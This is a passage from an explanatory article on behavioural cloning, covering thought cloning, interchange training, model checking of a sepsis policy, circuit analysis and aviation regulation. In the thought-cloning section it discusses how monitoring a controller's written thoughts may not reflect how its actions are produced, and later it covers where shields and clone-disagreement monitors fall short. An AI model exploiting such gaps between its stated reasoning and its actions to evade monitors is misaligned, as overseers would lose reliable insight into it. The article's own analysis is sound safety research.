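p(x₀ | s) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(x_L | x_{L−1}) × p(a | x_L)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product, which is the usual loss for the action plus a loss for each map. In a new maze, the network generates its own maps until the traced route reaches its current position.

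Yang and colleagues trained on at most 40 mazes and tested on ten new ones. Procedure cloning reached the goal in 100% of tests. An ordinary clone never reached it in the larger test mazes, although it almost always did in the mazes it had trained on. A third network, which learned to predict the maps as an extra output but did not use them to choose its action, did better than the ordinary clone only in the smaller mazes. The extra data was therefore not enough unless the network used the maps to choose its action.

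The maze network's design guarantees this dependence, because the network computes its action only from the last map. The tests measured success in new mazes. They did not examine the hidden units that turn one map into the next, and those units can still work in many different ways.

In other tasks, Yang and colleagues copied much less of the expert's procedure. For a robot that swept particles into two bowls, the only intermediate step was the position of its next target. The robot got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. In a set of small video games, the expert searched through a tree of possible moves, but the network learned only the best sequence the search found, in reverse order.

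Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, used sentences as the intermediate steps. Their task was a simulated grid of rooms with doors, keys and other objects, where the controller had to carry out written instructions. The expert was a hand-written program that kept a list of its current plans. Hu and Clune translated these plans into sentences such as "open red door to explore" and produced a million demonstrations with a sentence for every action. One part of the clone learned to write the next sentence, and another learned to choose an action based on it. At each step, the loss was

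−2 log π(sentence) − log π(action)

Thought cloning learned faster than behavioural cloning and had a significantly higher success rate at the end of training. It also did better than a network of nearly the same design and size trained only on actions, so extra parameters do not explain the gain. The advantage grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks.

A higher success rate does not prove that the actions depend on the sentences, because the part that chooses actions also receives the instruction and everything the controller has observed, and could ignore the sentence. Hu and Clune report that monitoring the sentences can stop unsafe behaviour almost perfectly, which shows that the sentences predict the actions. They also propose steering the controller by correcting its sentences, which works only if changing a sentence changes the action. Even if it does, the network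 may produce the sentence by a different process from the one the expert program used to form its plan.

### Swapping internal values

Interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, constrains the hidden units themselves. Someone writes down an algorithm for the task and chooses which hidden units should hold its intermediate values. During training, a program swaps the activity of these units between two inputs and trains the network to change its output as the algorithm predicts.

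The corridor cart's two braking rules, one based on distances and the other on times, show how a swap can separate mechanisms that always produce the same action. Suppose a developer wants a network to use the distance rule and chooses a group of hidden units to hold the distance that the cart will cover in two seconds. Training might use these two situations:

| | Speed | Obstacle | Distance in two seconds | Time to obstacle | Action |
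|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cart | 1 m/s | 3 m away | 2 m | 3 s | drive on |
| Fast cart | 2 m/s | 10 m away | 4 m | 5 s | drive on |

The program runs the network on the fast cart and records the activity of the chosen units. It then runs the network on the slow cart but overwrites those units with the recorded activity. Under the distance rule, the network now has a distance of 4 metres and an obstacle 3 metres away, so it should brake, even though neither cart brakes normally. The loss for this swap is

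−log π(brake | slow cart, with the chosen units copied from the fast cart)

If the units held the time instead, the swap would replace 3 seconds with 5. Both are above the two-second threshold, so the cart would drive on. The cart would also drive on if the network did not use the units at all. In either case the loss is high, and training pushes the network towards the distance rule.

The method needs no extra recordings of the expert, because the algorithm supplies the correct answer for each swap. Geiger and colleagues tried it on a task with images of handwritten digits, on following written commands in a grid, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It did better than training on additional examples or additional outputs. The researchers also tested the mechanism by swapping the networks' internal values, and found that networks trained with the method followed the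 chosen algorithm more closely.

Even so, passing such tests does not prove that a network uses the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that a match is necessary but not sufficient, because the same network can fit several descriptions. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two counted to detect duplicates. They built 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate, and scored how hard it was to tell the procedures apart using the networks' hidden activity, where 1 means indistinguishable. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

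The algorithm chosen for a clone may also differ from the expert's. A developer who believed that the expert used the distance rule, when the expert used the time rule, could still train a network that passed every swap and copied every action.

### When the expert is a person

Records of human behaviour usually show what people did but not how they decided to do it. Maia-3, a chess network trained to imitate human players, learned from their games and ratings. It takes a player's rating as an input, so a user can make it play like a beginner or an expert without changing its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off its attention heads one at a time to see where in the network they influenced a move. For moves that attacked the king and queen together, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the average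 position of this influence 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper in the eight-layer network.

Litman compares this shift towards deeper layers with evidence that stronger human players plan further ahead. But a deeper layer does not necessarily mean a longer plan. If it did, the shift should be larger for puzzles that require more moves, yet it was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves.

Hu and Clune hope to obtain human thoughts from the many online videos in which people talk while they play a game or do another task. The commentary may leave out the skills that people find hardest to put into words, which Michie and his colleagues had hoped to capture. A speaker may also give a plausible reason that had little to do with the choice. A network trained on these videos could learn to reproduce both the actions and the explanations, yet reach those actions by a different process from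 the person's.

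## How should a cloned controller be checked before it is used?

A clone can be less reliable than its expert. The reactor clones broke a safety limit that their expert never broke, so a developer has to check the clone itself. People disagree about whether that check needs to cover the inside of the network. Even if someone has proved that a clone never reaches an unsafe state, the way it chooses its actions may still matter, because the proof applies to a model of the environment and every model leaves things out.

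### What a proof covers

There is a strong case for relying on the proof. The probability that a cart ever hits a wall depends only on its induced Markov chain, so two clones with the same chain have the same probability of a collision. Learning that one follows the painted line and the other follows the wall doesn't change that probability. Anyone worried about something the model omits, such as a wet floor, can add it and repeat the calculation.

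The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. London concluded that doctors should ask for the same kind of evidence that a diagnostic program works, and put less weight on whether they can understand how it reaches a diagnosis.

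All this depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose that, in every state, the model's probability for any set of next states is within η of the true one. Over T steps, the true probability of a collision can then differ from the calculated one by at most

1 − (1 − η)^T

If η is 0.001, this worst case is about 0.095 for 100 steps and 0.63 for 1,000. A proof that a collision is impossible holds whatever the exact probabilities are, as long as the model includes every transition that can really happen. Calculated risks are more sensitive to the probabilities. Gross used COOL-MC to study a controller that schedules repairs for three bridges, and calculated a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over 20 years. The bridges' deterioration rates were invented for the example, and Gross warns readers to treat the figure with caution.

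Leaving a variable out of the model is worse than getting a probability wrong. The painted line runs beside the wall throughout the expert's building, so a modeller might record only the distance from the wall. That model has no state in which the line and the wall diverge, so it cannot be used to calculate what a line-following cart would do where they do. The modeller could add such states, but only after thinking of them. A modeller who knows that the clone follows the line has good reason to add them, along with states in which the line is worn or missing.

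The two positions are therefore compatible. Knowing the mechanism adds nothing to a correct proof about the states in the model, but it can help the developer find states the model lacks, add them, and check the clone again.

### A treatment policy that relied on earlier doses

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) combines model checking with feature attribution. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study used ICU-Sepsis, an MDP that other researchers built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. The MDP groups patients' conditions into 716 states, each described by 47 numbers, including blood pressure, age and the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. In each state, the policy chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

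Storm calculated that the best possible policy in this model gives patients an 87.51% chance of survival, while the worst gives 63.3%. Gross trained a neural network to copy the best policy's actions and then trained it further by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the training program replaced any non-optimal action the network chose with an optimal one. The finished network is therefore not a pure clone, but both stages taught it actions that were optimal in the same model. It gives patients the same 87.51% chance of survival as the best policy.

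Gross then tested the inputs in two ways. The first was to cut the network's connections from one input, rebuild the Markov chain and recalculate the survival probability. Cutting the earlier fluid dose lowered this probability the most. The second was to shuffle one input's values between states and see how the network's choices changed. By this measure, the earlier dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's changing condition. If so, it could fail wherever dose and condition are not related as they are in the model.

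These tests show that the network depends on the earlier dose, because removing it changed outcomes for the simulated patients. They are weaker evidence that the network makes little use of the patient's condition, because both tests change one input at a time and many of the other inputs carry overlapping information about how ill the patient is. Suppose a network added the earlier dose to the average of ten measurements that nearly always agree. The patient's condition would matter as much as the dose, but removing any single measurement would have only a tenth of the effect of removing the dose. Removing all the measurements of illness together would better test whether the network uses the patient's condition.

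Shuffling also creates patients who do not exist in the model, such as one with a large earlier dose and the blood results of someone who received none. The importance scores partly reflect how the network responds to these impossible patients.

The network did not copy its reliance on earlier doses from the expert, because Storm worked with numbered states and never used the 47 measurements. Many different rules could have produced the same actions in only 716 states. Gross analysed a single network, and one trained from another seed might have relied on other inputs.

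The study also did not test whether the policy fails when the recorded doses do not match the patient's condition. Model checking could test this too. Suppose a patient arrives from another hospital without a record of earlier fluids, and the software enters a zero. The 87.51% figure does not cover this patient, but someone could add such cases to the model and recalculate. The attribution results are a good reason to try this first. The answer would still apply only to the benchmark, which relies on records from 2001 to 2012 and which its creators say should not guide treatment.

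### When explanations disagree

The 82 taxi clones behaved identically, but their attributions produced about 70 different rankings of the inputs. These rankings could all be right, because each describes how one network responds to small changes in its inputs, not the task or the expert. So the ranking for one clone is not evidence about how another clone responds to its inputs.

A developer should therefore explain the network that will run. An average over many clones shows only what the training procedure tends to produce. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds treat the details of each seed as noise. That can be sensible in science, but for someone about to install one particular network in a cart, those details are part of the product.

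Two attribution methods can also give conflicting results for the same network, and then the developer needs an experiment to decide between them. If one method ranks the painted line as the most important input and the other ranks the distance from the wall first, the developer can move the line and see whether the cart follows it. An explanation deserves more trust if it correctly predicts the result of such a change, preferably one that could happen in use.

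### Choosing a controller that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should avoid the problem by using interpretable models instead of trying to explain black-box ones. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be equivalent to it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If many models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple enough to understand. In one of Rudin's examples, three rules that use only age, sex and the number of previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system whose formula is secret.

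The same approach can work for controllers. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that already performed well. On several simple tasks the trees did as well as the networks and were easier to verify. For a toy version of the game Pong, the researchers proved that their tree never loses.

Rudin's argument is most convincing when each input has a clear meaning, like age or speed. ALVINN's camera image had 960 points, and a short list of rules about the brightness of single points could not steer a van. Rudin and colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but these are still neural networks and take more effort to understand than three rules. A model can also be readable in principle but too long to read, like Bain and Sammut's landing procedure.

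Seeing how a model works does not always help people catch its mistakes, even when the model is short. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of flats with help from a simple formula. Those who could see the formula were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Several readable models may also fit the data equally well but give conflicting explanations, as Breiman's three equations did. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn how the expert thinks. It matters less to a developer who only needs to know what the chosen controller will do. The developer can choose a model with other desirable properties, such as never braking less when an obstacle is closer.

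### Looking inside the network

If a task does require a neural network, the developer might try to find the network's mechanism directly, for example by looking for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of the network's performance on a task. ACDC, a widely used program, starts with the whole network and applies activation patching, as in the Leela experiments, to one connection at a time. If patching a connection barely changes the output, ACDC deletes it.

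A network may have many such circuits. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched through every candidate explanation of some toy networks and found that several different circuits, and several interpretations, could pass the usual tests for the same network.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers ran ACDC three times on each combination of five models and five sets of tokens (words or parts of words), which gave them 75 circuits. The sets differed in how common their tokens were.

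ACDC found larger circuits for rare tokens than for common ones, with different connections, but these differences did not establish that the mechanisms were separate. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token sets were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping hidden activity between rare and common tokens showed that the internal representations were interchangeable.

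Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to switch between two rules to check that these tests could detect a real difference. In six of these networks, they first disabled components to confirm that the rules used different parts. The tests detected the difference in all six. The tests could still have missed very small differences in the language models, or differences inside a single component.

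A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score it. A common test keeps every outgoing connection from each selected component, including connections that ACDC had deleted. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A developer who used this test could wrongly conclude that a circuit explained the controller.

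Another approach is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break hidden activity down into features that people may be able to interpret. It usually has many more possible features than the original network has hidden units, but uses only a few at a time. If h is the hidden activity, ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and fᵢ is the strength of feature i, a typical training objective is to minimise

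‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of features, whose values cannot be negative. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Biderman and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who trained autoencoders on the same network from different random starting weights and found that the autoencoders could learn different features. In one comparison, using the language model Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features.

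In these experiments the network under study stayed the same, so the differences came from the tool. A developer who applies the tool once to each of two clones cannot tell this variation from a real difference between them. The solution is to run the tool several times on each clone. If two runs on the same clone share 30% of their features, and runs on different clones also share about 30%, the comparison gives no evidence that the clones differ. Hidden units in different clones have no common order, so the developer should match features by when they become active on the same inputs.

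Neither study tested cloned controllers, and inspecting a controller's internals may still reveal a fault, as it did in the Leela chess network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods, discusses how to combine them with tests of behaviour, and lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. Using a circuit to design new tests is more useful to a developer than using it to justify skipping tests.

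### Checks before and during use

The developer should verify the finished network, because checking the training procedure is not enough. All 100 taxi clones came from the same data and procedure, yet 18 of them could fail. A proof for one clone therefore does not cover another, and the developer needs to repeat the verification after any retraining. It also needs repeating if an engineer rounds the weights to fit the network onto a smaller computer, since rounding can change the chosen action when two scores are nearly equal. Verification will still miss situations that the model omits and requirements that nobody wrote down.

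Stress tests on clones trained from several seeds can reveal some of what the data left undetermined. The developer should choose these tests before seeing any results. For the corridor cart, they might include moving the line, covering a sensor and making the route longer. If a fraction q of seeds produce a clone with a given fault, the probability that k clones all lack it is (1 − q)^k. For a fault that affects 18% of seeds, five clones would all lack it 37% of the time, and it takes 16 clones to bring that probability below 5%.

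If the clones respond very differently to a test, the developer should collect more demonstrations of that situation. Keeping the clone with the best score instead is riskier because it may have done well by luck, so it would need a fresh test. Clones trained from different seeds can also give similar results and still be wrong. For example, if they all learned to brake only when the brake light is on, they would all fail in the same way.

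Several clones can also run side by side in use and trigger a warning whenever they choose different actions. The published results for the five taxi clones imply that, on every task of up to ten jobs, any first warning would have come while the taxi could still complete all the jobs. Storm showed that some plan, using only actions that at least one clone proposed, completes them all with certainty. Until the clones first disagree, they propose only one action in each state, so the taxi must still be following that plan. If they never disagree, the taxi follows the plan to the end and succeeds.

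Disagreement between clones is a warning, but it does not show which clone is right, and some disagreements are harmless, as when two routes are equally short. Clones that choose steering angles will nearly always differ slightly, so the developer has to decide how large a difference counts as disagreement. When all the clones share a fault, they can choose the same wrong action and give no warning.

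A run-time safeguard does not depend on the clones disagreeing. The simplest kind is a shield, which compares each proposed action with a list of safe ones and replaces it if necessary:

action taken = π(s) if π(s) is safe in state s, otherwise a safe alternative

In the earlier corridor example, a shield that replaced "forward" with "turn" in the side bay would free the second clone and raise its probability of reaching the dock from about 0.93 to 1. Gross used a shield to enforce optimal actions while training the sepsis policy.

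A shield can protect only against dangers its designers included, and it may share the clone's faulty sensors or inaccurate model. Its interventions can also take the clone into states the expert never visited. Developers should treat frequent interventions as a sign that the clone is operating outside the conditions it was trained for.

Another safeguard is to check whether actions have their intended effects. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) trained robot skills that output both a movement and a prediction of its effects, such as that the robot will be holding an object. The robot can use these predictions to monitor its progress and replan when something goes wrong. But the same network produces both the movement and the prediction, so errors in the two may occur together. A separate sensor in the gripper would be a more independent check.

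### What the European aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses differences between training runs in Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024. Under this guidance, developers who apply for approval should analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning how much the trained model changes when something in its training changes, such as noisy or replaced data or different random starting weights. They should separately verify the stability of the trained model, so that small changes in its inputs do not cause large changes in its output. A hundred clones could each meet this second requirement and still differ greatly from one another.

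EASA's research has followed the same division. EASA describes one task in its MLEAP project on approving machine learning as verifying the "robustness/stability" of both the algorithm and the model.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being prepared. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised learning, which includes behavioural cloning, but only in systems that assist people or work with them.

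EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, which the sepsis policy used after cloning. It also adds "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent during operation. That category would include a cloned controller that flew an aircraft without a pilot supervising it.

EASA (2026) also set out its approach in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. It suggests that authorities ask developers whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they will detect declining performance after deployment. An AI tool that an aviation company uses in its own work may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on unverified output in safety-related work. This distinction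 is much like the one between proof and mechanism.

The first proposal has not yet become law. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.
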